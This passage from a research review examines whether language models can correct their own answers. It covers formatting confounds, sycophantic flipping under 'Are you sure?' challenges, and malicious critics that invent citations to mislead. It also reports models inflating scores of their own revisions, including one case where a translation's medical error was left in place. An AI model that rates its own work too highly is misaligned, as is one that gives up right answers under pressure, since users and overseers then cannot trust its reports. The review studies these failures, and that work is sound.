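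The largest gain in Chen and colleagues' main experiments was 14.5 points, by the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The content change was only 0.8 points, and 19.8% of the first answers were unreadable. When they took the reasoning the model had already written in each pass and forced it to end with a valid letter, the gain shrank to 5.3 points. They made similar checks for other models and tests. In the six cases where at least 8% of first answers were unreadable, forcing a valid answer removed 55% to 85% of the gap between the total change and the content change (median 71%).

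The reason for the remaining gap is unclear. Some unreadable answers may have contained real errors that the second pass corrected, or the forced ending may have prompted a little new reasoning. On TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models still made a small gain, probably between 1 and 5 points, from changes in content rather than formatting.

Formatting can also make revision look more harmful than it is. Under an earlier set of prompts, revisions often ran out of tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model lost 21.3 points on GSM8K, compared with 1.7 under the repaired prompts. Negative results therefore need the same check as positive ones. Huang and colleagues added formatting instructions to their prompts for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

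### What a fair test requires

Kamoi and colleagues turned objections of this kind into a checklist. They first separate three claims that researchers often treat as one: that a model can improve its own best answer unaided, that it can do so with outside information such as a tool's output, and that feedback and revision give better final answers than other methods.

A fair test of any of these claims can't use ground-truth labels. A test of whether revision improves an answer must also start from the best first answer available, produced with a strong prompt and, where possible, the same tools and training as the revision step. It is therefore unfair to give a model a search engine only when it revises, because it could have searched before answering. But running a program and returning the error message is fair, since there is nothing to run until the model has written some code.

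A claim that feedback beats other methods requires a comparison with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation, such as a majority vote or a judge that ranks several answers. The first answer does not need to be strong. For all three claims, Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the feedback directly, such as by counting how often the critic detects an error. Most of the evidence they reviewed suggests that models can use reliable feedback but have trouble writing it.

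Several well-known early successes fail this checklist. Kim and colleagues used labels to decide when to stop, and Shinn and colleagues used them to generate feedback in one experiment. Some of the initial prompts in *Self-Refine* included examples with the wrong target labels, while its revision prompts had suitable examples. Studies that asked models to remove harmful content from their answers often hadn't asked for harmless answers initially.

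In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no earlier study had shown successful self-correction on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model. They made an exception for tasks that are much easier to check than to perform, such as naming several politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name as a separate, simpler question. They also accepted that feedback works when a reliable tool supplies it, and that training on large amounts of feedback can help.

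### The defenders' reply

Some defenders of self-correction argue that the sceptics' own prompts were biased against it. In *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) object that phrases such as "find problems" and "improve" imply that the first answer is wrong. They asked GPT-3.5 to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate one and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero. Huang and colleagues had used the default of 1.

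With these changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose slightly, from 75.92% to 76.00% when it gave a verdict before its reasons and to 76.49% when it gave the reasons first. On the 1,221 questions that Huang and colleagues had used, these gains would amount to one and seven more correct answers. The earlier fall to 38.1% therefore seems to have come mainly from the wording, the temperature or both. But avoiding that fall does not show that the model can correct its wrong answers, and gains this small are weak evidence that it can.

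Liu and colleagues also report a result that supports the sceptics' point about unequal prompts. When the first prompt did not ask for reasoning, a second pass that reasoned before judging raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt gave the same 75.92% without any revision.

Huang and colleagues anticipated the suggestion that a better-worded revision prompt might help. They argue that searching for the prompt that works best on a benchmark brings in feedback from people or known answers, and that the same effort could go into the first prompt. This is a fair objection to extensive tuning, but it is less convincing against replacing a leading question with a neutral one.

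A stronger reply comes from later models and from tasks whose answers are easy to check. Stav and colleagues measured gains on one such task, SAT. These gains are compatible with the survey's conclusion, which allowed for tasks of this kind. The disagreement is about the gains on BBEH and HLE, where checking an answer can be almost as hard as finding it.

Stav and colleagues meet several of the survey's criteria. They used no labels, had the same model perform every step, and reported all four outcomes, so readers don't have to infer corruption from totals. The main shortfall is the unequal prompts described earlier, which make HLE a fairer test than BBEH. On multiple-choice BBEH questions, two of the five models lost accuracy even though only the revision prompt allowed step-by-step thinking.

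In all of these tests, Stav and colleagues excluded questions for which the model returned no response, but that would not remove responses that lacked a readable answer, the problem that Chen and colleagues describe. They also did not compare the second pass with voting, so their results can support the claim that a second pass improves on the first, but not that it improves on a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

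Other recent work suggests that larger models depend less on labels. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests a self-improvement method in which a verifier writes feedback and a generator revises its solutions over several rounds. The gap between this method and one supervised with ground-truth labels narrowed as models grew and nearly closed at 12 billion parameters. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than a simpler one that used a single round of verification. The small gap is good evidence that the larger model could do without labels, but it doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra attempts.

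Most of the mathematical systems described earlier have the same weakness. *VERITAS* came closest to isolating the effect of the feedback's text, which accounted for about a tenth of the theorems found in the search phase. This contribution is much smaller than the gains that first drew attention to feedback loops.

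## The view that feedback leads models away from right answers

Other researchers worry more about the harm that feedback can do than about what causes the gains. They argue that even a false objection puts pressure on a model to change its answer, because any objection implies that the answer is wrong.

Feedback can lead a model away from a right answer in four ways. A bare challenge raises doubt without giving a reason. The model can mistake false claims for evidence. Real evidence can omit whatever supports the right answer. A model that scores its own revisions may also rate them too highly and keep changes that don't improve the answer.

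### Doubt raised by a bare challenge

The best-known test of challenging a model's answer without giving a reason is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023). Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, including school science, law and logical fallacies. The researchers then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with one of five short messages. Three only expressed doubt, such as "Are you sure?", and two added that a teacher or someone with a doctorate disagreed.

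Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. (The paper's breakdown by message implies slightly lower averages, about 42% and 16 points.) All ten models were less accurate after the challenge, with drops ranging from 1.3 points for Command-XL to 35.1 points for Claude 1.3.

Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But its baseline accuracy was 88.4%, so out of 1,000 questions it would change about 92 right answers and about 35 wrong ones. Even if all 35 became right, accuracy would fall by almost 6 percentage points.

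The wording of the challenge also mattered. Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" raised the average accuracy loss from 8.1 to 22.9 points, although it added no information about the question. Laban and colleagues suggest that models may learn this behaviour from training conversations in which users mostly challenge wrong answers. They trained Mistral-7B on artificial conversations in which the challenged answer was right half the time. The best version lost 3.8 points when challenged, compared with 9.5 before training, but versions trained on a single task did worse than the original.

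Some small models still behave this way. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pushback. When their first answers were wrong, the same pushback led them to the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At these rates, pushback would lower accuracy whenever a model initially answers more than about 25% of questions correctly.

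A bare challenge also does harm when it comes from a critic inside an automated system. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) separately varied the intent and knowledge of the critic, which they call a "judge". A constructive critic tries to help, a hypercritical one objects to every answer, and a malicious one objects only to right answers. The critic might know nothing about the question, rely on what the model learned in training, or search the web. Ming and colleagues tested hypercritical and malicious critics at all three levels of knowledge.

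Critics with no knowledge gave feedback chosen at random from a short list of vague complaints. After one round of this feedback, GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 96.5% to 76.0%. It fell this far even though GPT-4o had been told to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, fell only from 98% to 93%.

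### What happens inside the model

Liu and colleagues argued that neutral wording and a temperature of zero would prevent this kind of damage. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) followed both recommendations in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* and still found large losses in accuracy. They asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, then asked the models whether they were sure and told them to think and answer again.

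The table shows results for three of the models and a fine-tuned version of each. The correction rates are estimated from the reported accuracies and corruption rates.

| Model | Accuracy before → after the challenge | γ | c (implied) | γ after fine-tuning | c after fine-tuning (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% → 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% → 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% | 0% | 6% |
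| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% → 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% | 0% | 2% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B reversed most of its answers, whether right or wrong, and ended up about as accurate as a coin toss. Over ten rounds of challenges, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the Llama models with the tuned lens. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the tuned lens translates the state of each layer into scores for possible next words. The researchers compared the scores for the right and wrong answers to see which scored higher at each layer. The higher-scoring answer switched with an average frequency of 14.1% during self-correction, compared with 8.3% when the model first answered.

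In Llama-3-8B, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." produced almost the same pattern across layers, with a divergence of 0.0186 on a measure where zero means identical. A question that looks neutral to a person may therefore affect the model much like a flat denial. This evidence comes only from small open models, because the method used, the tuned lens, requires access to a model's internal states.

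For models without that access, Zhang and colleagues removed pieces of the conversation and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. The request to reconsider tended to have more influence than the original question when a model abandoned a right answer, and less when it kept one. Zhang and colleagues call this prompt bias and link it to language models' known tendency to give too much weight to the end of a prompt.

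Their first remedy, which follows from this explanation, is to repeat the original question after the challenge. This cut GPT-4o's loss from 4.9 points to 0.5, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 20.4 to 17.2, so the position of the question can explain only a small part of Llama's loss.

The second remedy was to fine-tune the models on conversations in which a right answer stays right after the challenge, using four for Llama and ten for the GPT models. This eliminated corruption in all three models in the table. However, Llama-3.1-8B seems to have stopped changing its answers, since its implied correction rate was only about 2% of its errors. GPT-4o kept most of its ability to correct itself and gained 4.1 points.

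Feedback also hurt performance on longer tasks. GPT-4o completed 35.1% of a set of simulated household tasks at first and 14.2% after reviewing its own work. In one case, a model that had moved two pillows one at a time tried to pick up both at once, which the simulation didn't allow. The drop was smaller on the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, where GPT-4o lost two points and o1-mini lost none.

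### False claims presented as evidence

A critic that gives reasons can do more harm than one that only expresses doubt. In Ming and colleagues' next set of tests, the critic was the same model as the reviser and could invent support for its objections. One version cited made-up research in a scholarly tone, and another tried to persuade the reviser conversationally. The table shows accuracy after one round with the scholarly critic. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and WinoGrande consists of sentences to complete with one of two options.

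| Model | Critic | ARC-Challenge | GPQA Diamond | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 92.0% | 32.6% | 74.8% |
| | Hypercritical | 66.7% | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| | Malicious | 63.1% | 14.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 95.3% | 38.3% | 72.4% |
| | Hypercritical | 68.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| | Malicious | 66.3% | 13.1% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | None | 96.5% | 44.1% | 87.1% |
| | Hypercritical | 54.6% | 33.9% | 39.8% |
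| | Malicious | 52.6% | 18.4% | 31.8% |
| o3-mini | None | 97.2% | 70.0% | 88.5% |
| | Hypercritical | 92.9% | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| | Malicious | 92.1% | 51.2% | 79.7% |
| o4-mini | None | 97.6% | 68.7% | 91.3% |
| | Hypercritical | 95.4% | 67.7% | 88.3% |
| | Malicious | 94.6% | 58.1% | 84.6% |

A malicious critic never objects to a wrong answer, so accuracy falls only because models abandon right ones. GPT-4o abandoned 45% of its right answers on ARC-Challenge and 63% on WinoGrande, while o4-mini abandoned 3% and 7%. A hypercritical critic usually lowers accuracy less because some of the answers it objects to are wrong. The difference between the two critics is small on ARC-Challenge, where there are few errors to correct, and large on GPQA.

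Ming and colleagues found no consistent difference between the scholarly and conversational styles across all models, but the conversational critic did more harm to the two reasoning models in 15 of 16 comparisons. When the critic was malicious, o4-mini's accuracy on WinoGrande fell to 71.7% with the conversational style, compared with 84.6% with the scholarly one. A model that resists invented citations may therefore still be swayed by a more direct appeal. A stronger critic could also do more harm. When GPT-4.1 was the malicious scholarly critic, Qwen's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 57.2%, about nine points lower than when Qwen criticised itself.

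When the hypercritical critic continued for four rounds, the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen alternately fell and rose, while that of o4-mini was much steadier. One common pattern of answers was right, wrong, right, wrong, right. We would expect this from a model that readily changes its answer when criticized, since the critic also objects to the new answer and may push the model back to its original one. The measured harm then depends on when the loop stops.

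In these experiments, the critic both disagrees with the answer and argues against it, so either could cause the change. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the argument. They showed seven models, with their reasoning modes turned off, arguments for wrong options on MMLU questions that the models had answered correctly, without any statement from a user that the answer was wrong.

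Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective on average than one-sentence arguments. The subject mattered more, with the average rate of abandonment ranging from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. Models can check their answers in mathematics, so this pattern fits the idea that feedback is safer where checking is easy. The experiment covered only right answers, so it didn't measure how often the same models would accept a sound correction.

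Even a bare assertion can lead a model away from a right answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested open models on short factual questions, separating the user's stance from any answer the user supplied. Challenges with no alternative answer made right answers unstable but rarely corrected wrong ones. When the user supplied a specific wrong answer, models often adopted it, whether or not the user also said the model was wrong. The suggested answer had more influence than the disagreement on these questions.

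### Real but one-sided evidence

Even true evidence can mislead. A web search for reasons to reject an answer may return genuine passages that support another one, and the reviser sees only those. Ming and colleagues built the WAFER-QA benchmark to test this case. For each question, a search agent based on GPT-4.1 looked for web evidence for an answer other than the labelled one. It repeated the search three times, and the question stayed in the benchmark only if every search found plausible evidence.

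The filter left 574 questions that come with a passage containing the answer and 708 that don't. Most questions failed it, including about 90% of those from DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. Ming and colleagues also left out subjects such as abstract algebra, where nearly every question has one unambiguous answer. WAFER-QA therefore measures what happens when contrary evidence exists, which isn't the case for most questions.

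On these questions, one round of criticism backed by web evidence cut the accuracy of GPT-4o and o3-mini by more than 50%. Both drops were much larger than o3-mini's drop from invented evidence on ARC-Challenge. The strongest of the five models, o4-mini, lost less accuracy. The losses are easiest to interpret on questions with a passage, because the passage determines the answer regardless of what is on the web.

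Without a passage, some questions may have more than one defensible answer, so a model that follows good evidence may be marked wrong without making a mistake. Ming and colleagues partly addressed this by letting models give several answers or say that the question was ambiguous. With a hypercritical critic, the models did so in only 14% to 27% of cases and otherwise committed to one answer.

Evidence can also mislead models when there is no hostile critic. Tran gave models a single sentence retrieved from a collection of documents. When the sentence didn't contain the right answer, it led models to correct at most 16% of persistent errors and abandon up to 70% of their right answers. Ordinary search systems often return text that lacks the right answer. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found a similar pattern for agents that use tools to answer questions and check facts. Reliable tool results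 improved accuracy, but agents given persistently misleading results did worse than agents given none.

### Inflated scores for a model's own revisions

Self-refinement can go wrong even when the critic and reviser are the same model and nobody tries to mislead it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied a loop in which a model scores its answer, revises it, and keeps the revision only if its own score goes up. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the model's score and the true score:

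bias = average of (model's score − true score)

The study's main test was translation into English from four less widely used languages. A perfect translation scores zero, and each minor error subtracts one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. In one example, GPT-4 mistranslated a sentence about mice that used to be diabetic, and a person scored the result −11. After two revisions the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 had raised its own score for the translation from −11 to zero. The revisions had mainly replaced words with synonyms and had not fixed the medical error.

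A human rater found the same trend in 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models. Over ten rounds of refinement, bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The rater found no measurable improvement in quality. An automatic measure did show gains in fluency, but the refinement was meant to improve accuracy, and that did not improve.

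This bias may have two causes. First, models may prefer a familiar style. When Xu and colleagues had models paraphrase translations from another system, the models overrated the paraphrases, although quality had fallen. Second, if scores contain random errors, a loop that keeps only higher-scoring versions will tend to keep those whose scores are too high by chance, even without any favouritism. A related test gave results consistent with this second explanation. Llama-2-7B's bias rose from 8.8 to 20.9 points as the number of candidates from which it chose its best translation rose from one to 32.

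This mechanism is less direct than the other three, because quality mostly stayed the same in these tests. Its main danger is false acceptance, as in the olympiad proofs that Dang and colleagues studied. Larger models showed less bias. Feedback from a program with access to a reference translation also reduced bias and improved the translations, but that reference is a kind of ground-truth label.

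### How far these results apply to ordinary feedback

The most obvious reply is that real critics don't object to everything. Ming and colleagues describe the hypercritical critic as more practical than the malicious kind they tested, which has to be able to identify the right answers, but even the hypercritical critic is an extreme case. In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT's feedback approved nearly all of its own mathematics answers. None of the experiments in this section measured how often critics in everyday systems object to right answers.

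Even rare false objections can lower overall accuracy on easy questions. Suppose GPT-4o's critic raises invented objections to only 5% of right answers, and GPT-4o gives in as often as it did to the malicious scholarly critic. Out of 1,000 ARC-Challenge questions, GPT-4o would start with 965 right answers, face about 48 false objections and lose 22 right answers. To break even, the critic would have to help it correct 22 of its 35 errors. Out of 1,000 GPQA questions, GPT-4o would start with 441 right answers, lose about 13 and need to correct only 2% of its errors to break even.

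Another objection to this view is that many tests don't allow responses long enough for the model to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave models the same bare challenge but varied the maximum response length. With a 96-token limit, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.3 points, which could be noise. With a 1,024-token limit, it rose by 5.7 points. The higher limit raised the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 12.3% to 43.2%, but it also raised the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones from 8.4% to 13.6%.

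Another problem with Lee's test is that the models had to choose their first answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. Much of the later gain may come from reasoning they could have done before that answer, which is the sceptics' objection about unequal prompts. Short replies also explain only part of the FlipFlop losses. Laban and colleagues capped replies at 200 tokens, but half of the replies to a challenge had 36 words or fewer, so most models stopped well before the limit.

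Evidence from newer models is mixed. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly with their reasoning modes off. They compared each challenged conversation with a copy without the challenge, to separate the effect of pressure from changes that happen whenever a model answers again. On moral questions, Claude Opus 5 didn't move under either of the two challenges they compared most closely, a bare challenge and an opposing opinion. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 when the user mildly questioned its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more under the mild question, by 21.7 points compared with 13.1, so a single score for resistance to pressure would hide which kind of challenge affects each model more.

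Moral questions have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and abandoned far more of its wrong answers than its right ones. Haiku 4.5, from the same company, usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

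Reasoning models are also not always more resistant. In Ming and colleagues' tests, o3-mini and o4-mini were much steadier than the other models under bare criticism. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the early reasoning model o1-preview lost 4.9 points on BoolQ, the same as GPT-4o. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that the most common failure of strong reasoning models under repeated pushback is to give a wrong final answer even though their written reasoning remains correct and supports the right option.

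## Does it matter whose answer is reviewed, and by which model?

Researchers designed most of the critics in the previous section to mislead. In ordinary systems, a model can review its own answer, or a second model can review it. Switching to a second model may change whether the critic wrote the answer, whether it sees the conversation that produced the answer, and how capable it is. Any of these changes could explain an improvement, and a new conversation with the original model would be enough to hide the earlier conversation from the critic.

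### Errors in a model's own output

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same errors in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains a question followed by a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer begins the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and the model can continue or stop. In Tsui's example, a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model explains that it is 2. When "The answer is 3" appears in the model's own reply, the model stops without correcting it.

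Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Models are often worse at correcting an error in their own output than the same error from a user. The blind spot is the percentage by which accuracy falls when the error is in the model's own output. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error comes from the user, but only 20% of the time when it is in its own output, has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's output, and letting the model continue, cut the average blind spot by 89.3%.

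The table gives the models' average accuracy on the three parts of the benchmark.

| Questions | Error in model's output | Error in user's message | Error in model's output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tasks | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K problems with inserted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Mathematics solutions with errors made by other models | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

"Wait" contains no information about the question, so the models must already have been able to reach many of the right answers. Tsui concludes that they did not use this ability because of how they were trained. In most of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the median example contains no phrases such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those sets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning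 models had little or no blind spot, so the problem mainly affects models that answer directly.

Because of this latent ability, a critique can raise accuracy just by making the model look again, even if the critique's content is useless. Comparing the critique with the word "Wait" alone would show how much the content adds.

The experiment does not fully separate authorship from position in the conversation. When the error comes from the user, the model also starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning. But Tsui found that the new reply is not the whole explanation. A pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity distinguished the two positions, and subtracting it while the model processed an error in its own output raised accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect.

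The 64.5% figure also comes from errors that the models had not made themselves. When Tsui showed three small open models their own real mistakes as if a user had made them, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Since every item in the benchmark contains an error, we also can't tell how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The FlipFlop results suggest that this could happen often.

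### The same conversation or a fresh one

In a fresh conversation, a model can't see that it gave the answer, which seems to make it more likely to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models given advice changed their answers 17.2% of the time when they could see their earlier answer and 33.2% when they could not. The self-bias in scoring described earlier also depends on where the output appears. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated output more favourably if it was in their own turn, mainly when they had just written it.

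*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh conversation leads to better feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, planted five errors in each, and then reviewed them under four conditions. Two reviews took place in the original conversation, the second with the first still visible, to control for the benefit of looking twice. The other two took place in fresh conversations, one with the user's original request and one without, to test whether knowing the purpose of the text helps.

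In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same texts to models from other companies. The table shows the results of both experiments. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
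| Claude Opus 4.6, second review | Original conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Request and text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

For Claude, the fresh review of the text alone was significantly better than a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a single review in that conversation. Song first reported an advantage over all three alternatives. The revised paper excludes one run of the single review because Song could not verify its records, and two of the three advantages are no longer significant. These data support doing a second review in a fresh conversation, but not the stronger claim that a model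 reviews its work better outside the conversation that produced it.

Even the remaining result is confounded, because Claude wrote its fresh reviews in English and the others in Korean, and the program that scored them looked for Korean keywords. Claude had also planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no reasoning that led to them. A model that has reasoned its way to a mistake may be harder to convince that it is wrong. Finally, the experiment measured only the feedback, and no reviser acted on it.

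### Accepting a correction

A model might find an error in its own work and still resist changing it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. For each of 85 drafts that broke a rule, a program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem without breaking another rule. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within its own conversation, and a different model decided on the same edit in a fresh one.

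Authors rejected 15.3% of the edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The 5.1-point difference is inconclusive. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by authors to 2.7 points more. Guey and Bougault caution that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

The fresh models were also different models from the authors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship or of the conversation. The four authors' rejection rates were all between 13.7% and 17.5%, while the fresh models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they judged. Much of the difference may reflect how strict the other models were. When authors rejected an edit, 38 of the 39 reasons they gave cited a flaw, such as a required name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme. Some of these objections may have been sound, since the program checked only the stated rules.

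The findings of Tsui, Song, and Guey and Bougault can all hold because the experiments set different tasks. Tsui's models had to detect an error in their own reply without being asked to check it. Song asked for a review, so the model only had to find the errors. Guey and Bougault also supplied the correction. Position in the conversation could matter a lot when a model isn't asked to check its reply, and much less once someone asks for a review or offers a specific fix. The experiments also used different models, and the two later experiments were too small to rule out moderate effects.

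### When the critic has the author's weaknesses

Jin, Zhao and colleagues found in *Verification Mirage* (2026) that a model may miss its own errors even in a fresh conversation. They had six open models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six. They ran each judgment in a fresh conversation and did not tell the judge which model had written the answer.

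All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After Jin and colleagues adjusted for how permissive each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it. For example, a model that accepts 60% of comparable errors by others would accept 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

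The model is more likely to be misreading the image in the same way twice than sticking to its earlier statement, because the conversation is new and the answer's author is hidden. When Jin and colleagues had models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the models repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. This explanation also fits Guey and Bougault's result, because a missing word is easy to see once someone points it out, while a misread scan may look just as convincing the second time.

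The same model could judge its answers better when given a narrower question. In one test, it identified a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then examined that detail without seeing either answer. It then stopped accepting 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. Medical images are an unfavourable case, however, as five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general image questions.

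### A more able critic

If models tend to repeat their own errors, a different model should be a better critic. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, examined a related question with 37 models and nine benchmarks. Their models acted as judges, accepting or rejecting answers without advising a reviser. The measure was

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

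This is roughly the improvement a model would get from making fresh attempts until the judge accepts one. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 540 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so 73% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is less than 3 points.

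Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Gains from self-judgment may be small partly because reasoning models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

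These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of using a different model family. A strong model's answers leave less room for improvement, and its remaining errors may be hard for any judge to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found this pattern in difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble detecting errors in Gemini's answers, so Gemini's difficulty with its own answers may not reflect a bias towards itself. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, were easier to catch, and Sonnet failed to identify errors in the stronger models' answers.

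Song's follow-up leaves the same ambiguity. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score among the reviewers that saw only the text, but it was not significantly ahead of Claude in a fresh conversation. In one run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews could come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using different models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 were only 4.1 points behind the mixed pair, and that difference was not significant.

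A second model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song used keywords to classify 1,995 false alarms raised by the other companies' models, and attributed 187 to such gaps. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool did not exist. A reviser that followed this kind of feedback could remove something correct.

### Help from a weaker and a stronger model

Reitich shows how much a model's ability can matter by having two models swap roles on the same 500 arithmetic problems. One model solved each problem, and the other could see that worked solution when it answered.

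| Model answering | Solution shown | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with solution | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's | 83.8% | 67.4% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2's | 34.6% | 85.2% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 |

In both cases the solution came from another model, but in one direction the correction rate was 39.5% and the corruption rate 27.2%, while in the other they were 80.4% and 5.8%. The difference in ability is the obvious explanation, although the models may also differ in how readily they follow a solution they are shown. Mistral's final accuracy was only 1.4 points above what Llama 3.2 achieved alone, so a system with access to both could have used Llama's answers directly and done nearly as well.

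Unlike a critique, a worked solution answers the problem without assessing the answering model's work, and Reitich did not ask that model to criticise or verify it. The result is therefore better evidence about exposure to another model's answer, as in multi-agent debate, than about feedback.

Another of Reitich's tests is closer to ordinary revision. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. When it was given only the task and its program, it broke 28. When it was also given material from Mistral, described as a "helper artifact", it broke 100. Seventeen programs failed both times, 11 failed only without the material and 83 failed only with it. Since Llama wrote and revised the programs in both conditions, the added text must account for most of the increase. But every program was correct at the start, so the test couldn't show whether the same material would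 help repair faulty ones.

### Errors that different models share

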